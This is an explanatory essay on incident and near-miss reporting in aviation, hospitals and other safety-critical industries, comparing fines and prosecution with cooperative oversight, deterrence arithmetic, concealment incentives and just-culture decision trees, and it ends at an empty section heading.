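# Punishment, cooperation and honest incident reporting in safety-critical industries

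## Why safety regulators depend on reports

Incident reporting means telling a regulator or a neutral body about things that went wrong or nearly did. Airlines, nuclear plants, hospitals and railways all do it in some form, and lawmakers have begun to ask the same of companies that build advanced AI. An incident is an event that harmed people or property, or weakened the safeguards against such harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

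Safety regulators depend on reports because they know much less than the people they regulate. They usually also have the power to punish whoever sends a report, and people who accept this dependence disagree about how regulators should use that power. Some want fines and prosecutions because they think companies disclose when hiding an incident would hurt them more than reporting it. Others want cooperative oversight and protection for those who speak up. A middle position is to cooperate first and keep the heavy penalties for concealment.

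### Who knows what went wrong

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while descending towards Dulles airport near Washington, killing everyone aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Investigators then discovered that six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach, narrowly missed the mountain and landed (NASA, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies*, 2026). That airline warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning pilots at other airlines. This gap led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, to fund the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary and confidential channel that NASA runs.

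An inspection could not have found the earlier event, because a near miss leaves no wreckage and often no record. If the crew keep quiet, only they know about it. The same is true when a nurse catches a wrong dose before giving it, or a plant operator closes a valve just in time.

Aviation regulators need reports of near misses because accidents are too rare to learn enough from. Broderick's *Aviation Safety's Toughest Challenge* reports that IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal occurrences worldwide among commercial jets and turboprops in 2025. Aircraft and air traffic control both rely on backups, so an accident usually takes several failures at once. Oster and Zorn (1989), in *Incident Data and Aviation Safety*, point out that heavier reliance on backups might only move the odds of an accident from one in three million to one in two million. In a country with ten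 million flights a year, that would raise the expected number of accidents from 3.3 to 5 a year, but chance alone routinely moves a count that small by about two in either direction. It could take most of a decade to be confident that anything had changed.

Near misses are far more common than accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm.

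Incident reports don't mirror accident statistics, though. Oster and Zorn compared the errors that US controllers made in spacing aircraft at high altitude with midair collisions and found a correlation of 0.20, based on only four years of usable data. They did not expect a steady relationship even with better data, because much safety work, such as installing collision-avoidance equipment, is meant to stop a hazardous event from ending in a crash. The near miss at Dulles showed where a trap was, but it did not measure how dangerous flying was that year.

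### Duties, channels and protections

Mandatory reporting is a legal duty to tell a regulator about listed events within a set time. Voluntary reporting covers events that no law requires anyone to report. Many systems have both. The European Union's aviation rules, as summarised in SKYbrary's *Regulation 376/2014*, require people to report occurrences that endanger an aircraft or would endanger it if not corrected, and provide for voluntary reports of other safety information. Wei and Heim found that mandatory systems generally cover serious harm, while near-miss systems tend to be voluntary.

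Organizations do not always report incidents, even when the law requires it. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services examined 94 cases of patient harm that hospitals had already recorded in their own systems (*Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*). Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of these cases to outside authorities, but they reported only 5. They voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79. Although these numbers are small, the ten missing reports cannot be explained by staff failing to notice the harm.

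The risks of reporting also depend on who reports. A pilot, controller or nurse risks losing a licence or a job, and occasionally risks a criminal record. A company risks fines, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and has lawyers to weigh those risks. But it can disclose only what its employees were willing to tell it. Wei and Heim note that the fear of being identified extends to a company's internal reporting system when the law requires the company to pass on reports with names attached.

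Employees may fear their employer more than the regulator. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people in the deadliest US aviation accident since 2001 (NTSB, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026). Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, the independent board that investigates transport accidents, told Congress that some staff in the FAA's air traffic arm feared retaliation for raising safety issues (*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, 2026). One specialist would not talk to investigators until her retirement was final. She then described events that staff were required to report but had not.

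Two protections address these fears, and people often confuse them. Immunity is a promise not to punish the reporter for the event reported, usually with exceptions for crimes and deliberate acts. Confidentiality means keeping the reporter's identity from the regulator, the employer or the public. A pilot who has only immunity may still lose the goodwill of the chief pilot, and one who has only confidentiality can still be punished if radar data or a passenger's complaint leads the regulator to the same event.

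Immunity can also be limited. According to the law firm Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a pilot who files in time under the FAA's programme can avoid the sanction, but the finding of a violation stands. Deliberate violations, criminal offences and accidents do not qualify. These exceptions follow what safety specialists call just culture, the rule that people should be punished for gross negligence and deliberate violations but not for honest mistakes. Full anonymity, where only the reporter knows who sent the report, protects people better than confidentiality does, but it leaves investigators unable to contact the reporter with questions.

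### Punishing the event and punishing the concealment

A regulator's mildest tool is a warning, often a letter that asks for a correction. The next steps are fines, then suspension or revocation of a licence, which stops a pilot from earning or an airline from flying. If officials suspect a crime, they can refer the case to prosecutors, but they then lose control of it. These steps are less separate in practice. The FAA has described licence suspension cases that ended in a payment, and others in which a company paid without any violation going on record.

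Any of these tools can be used against the event itself or against its concealment. The FAA used the term "operational error" for a controller letting two aircraft get closer than the rules allowed. Whistleblowers alleged that managers at the Dallas/Fort Worth radar facility were disguising such errors, and investigators identified 62 of them, 39 that managers had blamed on pilots and 23 that they had filed as "non-events". The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (2009) adds that FAA headquarters failed to notice, even though the agency had promised in 2005 that it would not let errors go unreported. One can consistently want all of those controllers forgiven for their errors and the managers punished for disguising them.

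The arithmetic of disclosure also changes with the target. Suppose an event carries a fine of $100,000 and the regulator would discover one hidden event in ten. A company that reports pays $100,000. A company that keeps quiet can expect to pay $10,000 on average. Doubling the fine leaves silence ten times cheaper and widens the gap in dollars. Now add a separate penalty for concealment. With F for the fine, C for the concealment penalty and p for the chance of discovery, reporting is the cheaper course only if

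F < p(F + C), which means C > F(1 − p)/p.

In the example, the concealment penalty C has to exceed $900,000 to make reporting cheaper than staying silent. If the regulator waives the fine for anyone who reports, reporting costs nothing and is cheaper than silence even without a concealment penalty. This calculation leaves out lawsuits, embarrassment, conscience and careers, which also affect real decisions.

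Waiving the fine for companies that report also gives them less reason to take care, since the fine was there partly to make them careful. Much of the dispute between punishment and cooperation is about how much this weakens the incentive, and whether regulators catch enough concealment for the penalty for it to be a deterrent.

Most failures to report may not be concealment. For the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, reviewers identified harm to Medicare patients, then asked the hospitals whether their systems had recorded it. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that of 266 events at 154 hospitals, 49 percent were missing from those systems and the status of another 16 percent was unclear. For 46 percent of the missed events, staff had not thought of what happened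 as harm. For 18 percent, recording it was not standard practice. Penalties for concealment do little when a nurse sincerely believes there was nothing to report, and a clearer definition of harm might do more.

### Reading a count of reports

The reporting rate is the share of events that people report. It is rarely known, because nobody knows the total number of events. Regulators see only the number of reports, which is the number of events multiplied by the reporting rate.

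Suppose 1,000 events occur in a year and people report 100 of them, a rate of 10 percent. The next year, 300 reports come in. There may have been 1,000 events again and the rate rose to 30 percent, which would be good news. But 300 reports would also result if 3,000 events occurred and the rate stayed at 10 percent, if 600 occurred and the rate rose to 50 percent, or if 6,000 occurred and the rate fell to 5 percent.

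Falling report counts are no easier to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows voluntary reports from its members dropping from 210 in January to 146 in June, and lists the season, safer flying and lower participation as possible reasons. Counts of the same kind of event can also move in opposite directions in two reporting systems. In Oster and Zorn's figures, pilots' reports of near midair collisions to the FAA rose from 589 to 1,063 between 1984 and 1987, while reports to NASA's system fell from 530 to 371.

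Independent detection, where it exists, is the best way to tell whether a rise in reported errors reflects better reporting or more danger. Between fiscal years 2009 and 2010, reported operational errors in the US rose 53 percent, from 1,234 to 1,887. The FAA attributed most of the rise to better reporting, through a new non-punitive programme for controllers and new radar software. But the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) records that errors also rose 39 percent, from 353 to 489, at the en route centres, which handle high-altitude traffic. Those centres had used automatic detection for years, so greater candour is unlikely to explain the increase. A further 147 of the new errors were landings in Southern California that had been legal under a waiver until officials revoked it. Together these account for 283 of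 the 653 extra errors. The remaining 370 could reflect honesty, the new software, easier replay of radar and voice recordings, stricter marking or more danger. The auditors could not separate these causes because the FAA had no reliable baseline.

Automatic detection can also change the behaviour it measures. In the 1980s the FAA installed a program at en route centres that recorded every breach of the spacing rules, and controllers called it the "snitch patch". Recorded errors there rose from 164 in 1982 to 1,497 in 1984. Controllers responded by spacing aircraft well beyond the required five miles.

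A detector also needs a threshold, and the Washington collision shows how much the choice of threshold matters. The table's figures come from Homendy's testimony, except for the last row, which comes from FlightGlobal's account of the NTSB's preliminary findings. Monthly and multi-year figures are converted to yearly ones.

| Close encounters near Reagan National | Period | Per year, roughly |
|---|---|---|
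| Helicopter close calls in pilots' voluntary reports | 2020–2024 | 18 |
| Helicopters on two set routes within 500 ft of an airliner | 2018–2025 | 67 |
| Cockpit collision alarms ordering a manoeuvre, within 10 nautical miles | 2023–2025 | 180 |
| Helicopter and airplane within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 ft vertically | 2021–2024 | 4,680 |
| Helicopter and airplane within about 1,500 ft sideways and 200 ft vertically | 2021–2024 | 26 |

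The number of pilot reports equals about 0.4 percent of the 4,680 encounters and about 70 percent of the 26. Neither figure is a true reporting rate, since the periods differ and the totals do not match reports to flights, but many of the 4,680 were presumably routine traffic that no pilot would think worth reporting. Automated data also depended on human judgement. FAA software flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, though pilots and controllers were reporting close calls at the time. Several of the voluntary reports also described problems that radar data could not show, such as trouble when one controller handled helicopters and airplanes together, as on the night of the collision.

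Inspectors can check on hospitals by reading patient files, much as radar is used to check on aircraft. An earlier review, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that hospitals' reporting systems captured 14 percent of harm events. The later review's figures are not evidence of a great improvement, because it also counted other surveillance systems. Reporting rates can be high in some settings. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA, probably in part because nobody is blamed for them.

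Audits of records can only check events that someone recorded. After the Dallas affair, auditors checked 372 events at other facilities and found that staff had misclassified 3, which is good evidence that the relabelling was local. It is much weaker evidence about how many errors went unreported, because terminal facilities then relied on controllers to report their own errors.

A change in the law can help when it alters the duty to report but not the underlying activity. Wei and Heim describe research by Kesari on US states that excused companies from reporting thefts of encrypted data. Companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. These complaints are more useful than a count of the companies' own reports because they come from customers and do not depend directly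 on the companies' candour.

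## The case for fines and prosecution

People who want regulators to punish violations argue that many violations are deliberate. An airline may postpone an inspection because the aircraft is earning money, or a plant may understaff a shift because the extra workers would cost more than the last fine. A company that profits from a violation will probably repeat it and has no reason to report it. On this view, companies will operate safely and report honestly only when the alternative costs them more.

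### The arithmetic of deterrence

Economists usually start from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), the reprint of an article that Gary Becker, of the University of Chicago, first published in 1968. Becker assumes that people break the law when it leaves them better off than spending their time and money on something else. If Y is the income from an offence, f the punishment in money terms and p the chance of conviction, the offender's expected utility is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y). For someone indifferent to risk, this comes down to Y − pf. With g for what a violation is worth and F for the fine, the penalty deters when

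pF > g.

Suppose an airline saves $40,000 by skipping an inspection, the regulator catches one skipped inspection in ten, and the fine is $100,000. The airline then pays an average of $10,000 in fines per skipped inspection and gains $30,000. The regulator can make skipping unprofitable by raising the fine above $400,000 or by catching more than four in ten.

Becker then asks whether to raise the chance of conviction or the severity of punishment. Catching offenders takes police, judges and lawyers, while a fine costs society almost nothing because somebody else receives the money. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is a very large fine and very little detection. But Becker notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is extreme, and that people with experience of the courts generally thought the chance of conviction mattered more than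 the severity of the sentence. Becker cites estimates for seven US felonies that mostly support this view, but these were crimes such as burglary and car theft, so the estimates are weak evidence about airlines or hospitals.

### Fines that companies can absorb

Many scholars of corporate crime think that real fines are far too small to satisfy Becker's inequality. Coffee (2022), a law professor at Columbia, argues in *Crime and the Corporation* that companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business. He cites Brandon Garrett's calculation that fines on public companies between 2001 and 2012 averaged 0.04 percent of the company's market value. For a company worth $50 billion, that is $20 million. In nearly half of the 255 criminal cases in Garrett's study, the company paid no criminal fine.

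Share prices seem to support the same conclusion. When the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook a record $5 billion in 2019, the stock rose 1.8 percent on the day. Coffee treats this evidence cautiously because a company's shares often fall much earlier, when investors first learn that a case is likely. The scandal may be the main deterrent, with the fine adding little. That strengthens the case for enforcement, but if publicity does the damage, a company has a reason to hide an event even when the fine is trivial. Coffee also concedes that nobody can calculate the expected penalty properly, since nobody knows how many violations go undetected.

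The shareholders who pay a fine could rarely have prevented the violation. Coffee gives the example of a junior manager who bribes foreign officials to win business. Senior managers have some idea that it is happening but never authorised it, so prosecutors are unlikely to convict them. They can keep pressing their juniors for results and are better off not asking how they get them. A maintenance director could easily be in the same position as these senior managers.

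In *Criminally Bad Management*, Buell (2017) sees managers as prime targets for incentives because they have so much leverage over employees, but thinks civil liability and pay arrangements have only limited effects on them. In *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Anat Admati, Nathan Atkinson and Paul Pfleiderer argue that changes to managers' compensation often weaken the deterrent effect of penalties and may undo it entirely. Insurance and indemnities, under which the company covers a manager's costs, can do the same.

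The main reason for putting named people at risk of prosecution is that a company can reimburse an executive's fine but can't serve the executive's prison sentence. Scholars who make this argument have in mind the people who set budgets, targets and pay, rather than the air traffic controllers whom prosecutors have sometimes charged after accidents.

Coffee would withhold incentive pay from the whole senior team while a convicted company is on probation. Prosecutors would not have to prove which executive knew what, and every executive would have a reason to ask about possible wrongdoing. Coffee does not go as far as making managers criminally liable for negligence, which would punish them for what others did.

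### What victims' families want from a trial

Families also have an argument for prosecution that does not depend on deterrence. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 crash of an airliner from Rio de Janeiro into the Atlantic, which killed all 228 people aboard. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that a lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023, finding some imprudent errors but no indisputable causal link to the accident. The appeals court held the companies solely responsible. Relatives had pursued the case for 17 years, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Appeals court finds Air France and Airbus guilty of corporate manslaughter* (2026).

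Air France and Airbus each had to pay €225,000, the maximum fine for involuntary manslaughter. The two fines together came to a little under €2,000 for each person killed. Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* calls the penalties symbolic but predicts significant damage to both companies' reputations.

In September 2026 a Paris court imposed the same maximum on Swiftair, the Spanish owner of an aircraft that crashed in the Sahel in 2014 with 116 people aboard. Prosecutors had asked for it, according to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026). The headline of France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reports the families' relief, 4,449 days after the crash.

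A €225,000 fine would not change how Airbus designs aircraft, but the families won a public finding, from a court independent of the industry, about who was responsible. A regulator that settles privately with an airline can't give them that, even if the settlement makes flying safer. Deferred prosecution agreements, such as the one Boeing signed after the 737 MAX crashes, have a similar weakness. Under these agreements, prosecutors suspend charges while a company meets conditions. Coffee thinks companies like them partly because they avoid the publicity of a trial.

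Trials like these are less useful for getting incidents reported. They came twelve and seventeen years after accidents that the whole world already knew about. A conviction for a crash has little bearing on whether a company reports a near miss that only its own staff have noticed.

### Reporting duties without sanctions

Defenders of punishment rely on a penalty for non-reporting to influence that decision. If a law requires reports but attaches no sanction, F and pF are both zero, however likely discovery is. Almost any company gains something by staying silent, even if it only saves lawyers' time and avoids embarrassment, so only the companies that would have reported anyway will comply. This could explain why the hospitals passed on only 5 of the 15 harms they were required to report, although carelessness could explain it too.

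Lawyers' advice is more direct evidence. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen describes many instances in which outside counsel advise a company not to report its own violation because the government is unlikely to find it. Coffee likewise concludes that companies rarely report themselves, despite legal incentives. He cites research by Eugene Soltes, who estimated from the internal records of several large multinationals that each firm recorded at least two instances of misconduct a week. Much of this may be petty, and the law does not require companies to report all of it. Still, companies know about far more misconduct than the public enforcement record contains.

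In the Blue Sky post, Admati and two co-authors favor audited reporting duties over reduced penalties for companies that report themselves, because they think reduced penalties can make the original misconduct more profitable.

### Larger fines also reward hiding

The main theoretical objection is that offenders can do something about p. They can alter a log, relabel an error, or make sure that nobody writes it down. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, models offenders who spend money to lower their chance of being caught, and shows that the highest possible fine is then not necessarily the best one. Suppose that hiding a violation costs c and cuts the chance of discovery from p0 to p1. Hiding pays when

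(p0 − p1)F > c.

The left-hand side grows with the fine. Suppose the airline can doctor its maintenance records for $10,000 and cut the chance of discovery from 10 percent to 2 percent. The table gives its expected cost for each course of action.

| | Fine of $100,000 | Fine of $500,000 | Fine of $1.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the inspection | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Skip it and leave the records alone | $10,000 | $50,000 | $160,000 |
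| Skip it and doctor the records | $12,000 | $20,000 | $42,000 |

With a $100,000 fine, the airline skips the inspection and doesn't hide it. By Becker's inequality, a $500,000 fine should be enough to make it inspect, but it skips the inspection and falsifies the records. Aircraft are no safer, and the regulator detects one case in fifty instead of one in ten. Only the largest fine makes the airline do the inspection. Becker's cheapest policy, with huge fines and few inspectors, is the most vulnerable to this kind of concealment.

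The table also assumes that the airline is choosing in advance. If a mechanic missed the inspection by mistake, the airline can no longer choose the first row. It can only leave the records alone or doctor them, and with a fine of $1.6 million, doctoring them saves $118,000. So the fine that stops deliberate violations also gives the airline the most reason to hide an honest mistake. A regulator who can't tell the two apart can't set a single fine that works for both.

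Defenders of punishment have three replies, and all of them leave the original fine in place. One is the concealment penalty, C. Hiding then pays only if

(p0 − p1)F > c + p1C.

With the $500,000 fine, C has to exceed $1.5 million to keep the airline from doctoring its records. By the formula for reporting against silence, C would have to exceed $4.5 million to get the airline to come forward if it still had to pay the fine and the chance of discovery were one in ten. These sums are large compared with a $40,000 inspection, and Becker's worry about unwilling judges and juries applies to them too.

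Better inspection can deter concealment with smaller penalties. If inspectors catch more than 8 percent of doctored records, up from 2 percent, hiding a violation no longer pays at the $500,000 fine, even without a concealment penalty. To catch that many, they need evidence the company doesn't control, such as radar recordings or a supplier's invoices for parts.

Whistleblowers also raise p1, and they make hiding harder because the company has to keep more people quiet. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, list US laws that pay cash rewards for information on insider trading and on fraud against the government, and a Californian law that makes managers personally liable for failing to report certain violations. Whistleblowers exposed the relabelled errors at the Dallas/Fort Worth radar facility. But as Arlen told Corporate Crime Reporter, somebody still has to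 investigate their allegations. If prosecutors come to rely on companies to investigate themselves, they may cut their own investigators, and a company that keeps quiet can then feel safe.

### Companies that would rather not know

A company can also avoid finding out about its violations. US law generally holds a company responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work, even when they break company rules. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor at New York University, argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that this strict liability can discourage a company from policing its own staff.

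Monitoring can lower a company's expected fines by deterring some violations, but it can also raise them by producing evidence of the remaining violations that the government may obtain. Arlen and Kraakman illustrate this with a firm in which five employees break the rules if nobody monitors them, and the government detects each violation with a probability of one in five. If the fine for each detected violation is F, the firm's expected fines are 5 × 1/5 × F, or F. With monitoring, only three employees break the rules, but the probability of detection rises to one in two. Expected fines are now 3 × 1/2 × F, or 1.5F, and the firm has to pay for the monitoring as well. Monitoring therefore leaves the firm worse off even though it prevents two violations, and a higher F makes the difference larger.

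Monitoring can also lower expected fines. If it cuts the violations to two and raises the chance of detection only to one in three, expected fines fall from F to two-thirds of F, and a programme that costs less than a third of F pays for itself. Even then the firm monitors too little, because its saving is smaller than the harm the programme prevents. Strict liability can backfire, then, but how often it does is an empirical question. Coffee doubts that companies face too much deterrence.

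Arlen and Kraakman write mainly about deliberate wrongdoing such as securities fraud, though they think the basic structure of their analysis carries over to accidents where liability is strict. An airline's internal reporting system closely resembles their monitoring programme, since it prevents some errors but also creates records that prosecutors can subpoena. The problem is much smaller for crashes. Everyone knows when a crash has happened, so an airline gains little by not looking, and strict liability gives it good reason to prevent one. The problem is most serious for near misses and unnoticed violations, the events regulators most need to hear about.

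Arlen (2012), in *Corporate Criminal Liability*, still concludes that deterring corporate crime generally takes criminal liability for both individuals and companies. Arlen and Kraakman would impose duties on companies to monitor, investigate and report, and reserve the heaviest penalties for those that breach them. In their example, the firm chooses to monitor because, if it does so properly, it no longer pays extra for what it finds.

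Arlen would still impose civil penalties on a company that did everything right, because otherwise it could reward its staff for breaking the law, report them and keep the profits. Arlen also opposes letting companies off merely for having a compliance programme, since an effective one is "all too easy to fake". Courts would have to judge whether the monitoring was effective, and will sometimes get it wrong. Arlen and Kraakman accept those errors because even a badly designed duty to monitor produces some monitoring, while strict liability may produce none.

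## The case for cooperative oversight

Deterrence works by influencing people's choices. An airline can weigh the savings from skipping an inspection against the likely fine, but a pilot who mishears a number hasn't chosen to do so. People who favour cooperative oversight think that most incidents in cockpits, control rooms and operating theatres result from unintended mistakes. They argue that a regulator who punishes these mistakes prevents few of them and loses the testimony of the people who made them.

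### How accidents get through several defences

Hazardous industries protect themselves in layers, with alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained staff and written procedures. The psychologist James Reason compared these layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Reason (2000) explains in *Human error* that a hole in one slice seldom matters because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment.

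Reason attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are slips, mistakes and rule-breaking by people in direct contact with the patient or the machine, and their effects usually pass quickly. Latent conditions result from earlier decisions by designers, managers and procedure writers. They include understaffing, fatigue and alarms that staff don't trust, and they can persist for years before contributing to an accident.

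A hypothetical example shows why latent conditions matter. Suppose three defences each fail once in a hundred times, independently. All three then fail together once in a million times. Now suppose that on one shift in a hundred, understaffing makes each defence ten times as likely to fail. On those shifts all three fail once in a thousand times, which raises the overall rate to about eleven in a million. About nine in ten accidents then happen on understaffed shifts. Investigators will probably find somebody who made a mistake in each one, but dismissing that person does not fix the understaffing.

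Front-line staff often know about these weaknesses first. In *Just culture*, Dekker (2008) retells the case of an anaesthetist whose drawer held two vials side by side, both with yellow labels and yellow caps. One held a paralysing drug and the other held the drug that reverses it. He gave the patient more of the paralysing drug by mistake, though no harm followed. When he told his colleagues, he learned that they had made the same mistake and knew the danger, but none had spoken out. The hospital could have separated the vials for almost nothing if it had known.

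Fear of punishment may not explain why people don't report incidents. *Engineering a Safety Culture* (Reason, 1997) lists other reasons, including the extra work, a wish to forget and doubt that managers will act. Protection from punishment can remove only one of these obstacles, though Reason thinks a lack of trust is the largest.

Legal experts disagree about whether fear of punishment also makes people more careful. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by GAIN, an aviation network of industry and government, quotes both sides. The American Law Institute argued in 1962 that people who know they can be punished for inadvertently creating a risk have an extra motive to take care. Two legal scholars, Robinson and Grall, replied that a person who is unaware of a risk arguably can't be deterred. Both could be right, since the threat of punishment may persuade a pilot to sleep properly before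 a flight but can't stop the pilot from mishearing a word. The case for cooperative oversight requires only that regulators lose more when people stay silent than they gain from the extra care.

### Sorting honest errors from offences

Reason argues against a blanket amnesty because staff would not take it seriously and it would offend their sense of justice. They usually know who the habitual rule-benders are, and seeing them go unpunished hurts morale. A just culture therefore still allows punishment for gross negligence and deliberate violations.

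FlightGlobal's *Eurocontrol bemoans reluctance of staff to report lapses* quotes a definition from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, that adds a test of competence. The definition protects front-line staff for acts and decisions that fit their training or experience. The EU's Regulation 376/2014 has a similar definition.

Reason illustrates the sorting with a case from 1975. A Boeing 747 was descending towards Nairobi when a controller cleared it to 7,500 feet. The co-pilot heard "five zero zero zero" and set the autopilot to level off at 5,000 feet, about 300 feet below the airfield. The aircraft came out of the cloud little more than 200 feet above the ground, and the captain reacted in time. It later emerged that the co-pilot had picked up a tapeworm on holiday and was treating himself with unauthorised drugs that can cause drowsiness and nausea.

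Reason's decision tree takes a case like this through five steps:

1. Did the person intend both the act and its consequences? If so, it is sabotage or something similar, and probably a matter for the police.
2. Had the person taken alcohol or an unauthorised drug? A medical reason lessens the blame.
3. Did the person knowingly break a safe procedure? This may be reckless if the procedure was workable. If it was not, the system is mostly at fault.
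4. Would a comparably qualified colleague probably have done the same in those circumstances? If so, the person is blameless. If not, investigators look for gaps in training or selection, and consider negligence if they find none.
5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? This may call for retraining or a different job, but it doesn't make the latest error more blameworthy.

The co-pilot did not mean to fly into the ground, so the case passes the first step, but it stops at the second because of the drugs he had taken. Reason classes it as substance abuse with mitigation, a grey area just on the lenient side of the line, and puts recreational drug use on the other side. Without the drugs, the outcome would probably have depended on the fourth step. If other co-pilots could easily have misheard the same clearance, the airline would have had no reason to punish him and a good reason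 to look at how its crews check altitudes.

The tree has no separate place for a shortcut that everybody takes. Safety specialists often call this at-risk behaviour, in which people choose to break a rule but either no longer notice the danger or believe it is justified. GAIN reproduces a chart by the psychologist Patrick Hudson, who recommends coaching people at every level for condoning routine violations. The table shows how the same altitude error could fall into each category.

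| Category | How the error might come about | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The co-pilot mishears the altitude and the crew's normal checks miss it | No punishment; better checks |
| At-risk behaviour | The crew skip a check that most crews on the route skip | Coaching for the crew and for managers who tolerated it |
| Gross negligence | The co-pilot flies after taking recreational drugs, knowing the risk | Discipline, and possibly prosecution |
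| Intent | The co-pilot sets a dangerous altitude on purpose | Referral to the police |

Gross negligence, or recklessness, means consciously disregarding an obvious risk. Ordinary negligence means failing to see a risk one should have seen. The categories in GAIN come from David Marx, an aircraft engineer who later earned a law degree. Under his approach, ordinary negligence does not lead to discipline, though a civil court can still make a negligent person pay damages.

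### Rules that do not fit the workplace

Companies have a similar complaint about inspectors who punish every breach alike. *Going by the Book* (Bardach and Kagan, 1982) describes an inspector from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) who cited an aluminium smelter because its lunchrooms had no rear exits. OSHA feared that spilled molten metal could start a fire in the corridor and trap the workers inside. The company's safety director replied that the walls were cinder block, that only the door could burn, and that nothing like this had happened in 15 years. Rear doors for ten lunchrooms would cost $60,000, money he wanted to spend on reducing larger risks.

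Bardach and Kagan also put together a reply from their interviews with regulators. OSHA and its state partners covered almost five million workplaces, so the rules could not fit each one, but companies could apply for an exemption. Inspectors with the power to waive rules on the spot would be open to bribery and intimidation, and not all 3,000 of them had the training or character to use that power well. Bardach and Kagan think both sides are right, because a rule can do good overall and still be senseless at a particular site.

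They worry more about how companies react. Managers who expect a citation for every deviation do only what the rule requires and stop asking the inspector for advice. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) draws on this work to warn that mostly punitive enforcement fosters an organised business culture of resistance. Companies exploit loopholes, officials write narrower rules to close them, and inspectors spend their time in court.

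The smelter is weak evidence for this claim. Its parent company received about 225 citations a year and paid $25,000 in fines over seven years, or roughly $16 per citation. Someone who believes in deterrence could fairly say that OSHA had never tried a serious penalty. Even a union safety officer agreed that the company took safety seriously, so we can learn little from its experience about companies that do not.

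Bardach and Kagan also cite Chester Bowles, who ran US price controls during the Second World War. *Cooperative Implementation of Federal Regulations* (Michael, 1996) reports that Bowles reckoned 20 percent of people would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the remaining 75 percent would go along as long as they thought the evaders would be caught. These figures are one administrator's impression, but if they are roughly right, a regulator can cooperate with most companies only if it also catches the few that cheat.

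### Auditing the company's own system

Process-based oversight is meant to avoid the lunchroom problem. *Management-Based Regulation*, which cites Bardach and Kagan for the idea, describes an approach in which the regulator requires companies to make their own plans and internal rules for reaching a public goal, such as safe flights. The regulator does not prescribe equipment or set a required result.

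Reason illustrates the difference with an invented incident. A crew taxiing at a busy airport are still getting loading figures from the company. The co-pilot is overloaded, doesn't manage to tell the captain, and forgets the checks before take-off. When the crew apply power, a horn warns them that the flaps are not set, and they abandon the take-off. An inspector who goes by the book would find a missed checklist. An airline with a working safety system should also find out why crews were handling loading figures while taxiing.

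British Airways built such a system in the 1990s. The airline identified hazards partly through compulsory pilot reports, and normally disciplined a reporter only for risks that no reasonably prudent colleague would have taken. Pilots could add a confidential questionnaire about what led to the event. The airline also checked flight recorder data for anything outside safe limits, so it could find what pilots left out. After a serious event, a union representative discussed it with the crew without telling managers who they were.

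Safety staff then graded each event from A to E by how severe and how likely a recurrence would be. They recorded whether they were still investigating, had identified a remedy or had put one in place, and they monitored the effects. In the invented incident, the remedy might be to send the loading figures before the aircraft leaves the gate. If it worked, flight recorders should register fewer flap warnings.

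A regulator can audit this system by picking a hazard from the log and following it through to the remedy. Inspectors can also start from an event known from radar data and check that it appears in the log. If the airline keeps recording the same hazard and never fixes it, inspectors have a finding against the company even if no pilot broke a rule. The FAA follows similar reasoning in its Compliance Program, which favors correction over penalties for unintentional violations.

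Michael surveyed US programmes in workplace safety, food, pollution and transport that left many compliance decisions to companies. Michael concluded that the programmes did better when the rules gave companies choices they were competent to make, the companies gained something that offset the extra cost, and they reported their own compliance to an agency that monitored them closely and kept some direct enforcement in reserve. Michael both set these conditions and judged the programmes, so the survey is an informed reading of the cases and not an independent test.

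Collecting reports doesn't by itself make work safer. In a Swedish study that Reason describes, workers made more suggestions under a new reporting scheme, but accidents did not fall significantly. After researchers trained staff to recognise critical incidents, injuries became 56 percent less severe but no less frequent. The study mainly concerned injuries to individual workers, which may have different causes from crashes and reactor accidents.

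### Who decides, and what victims are owed

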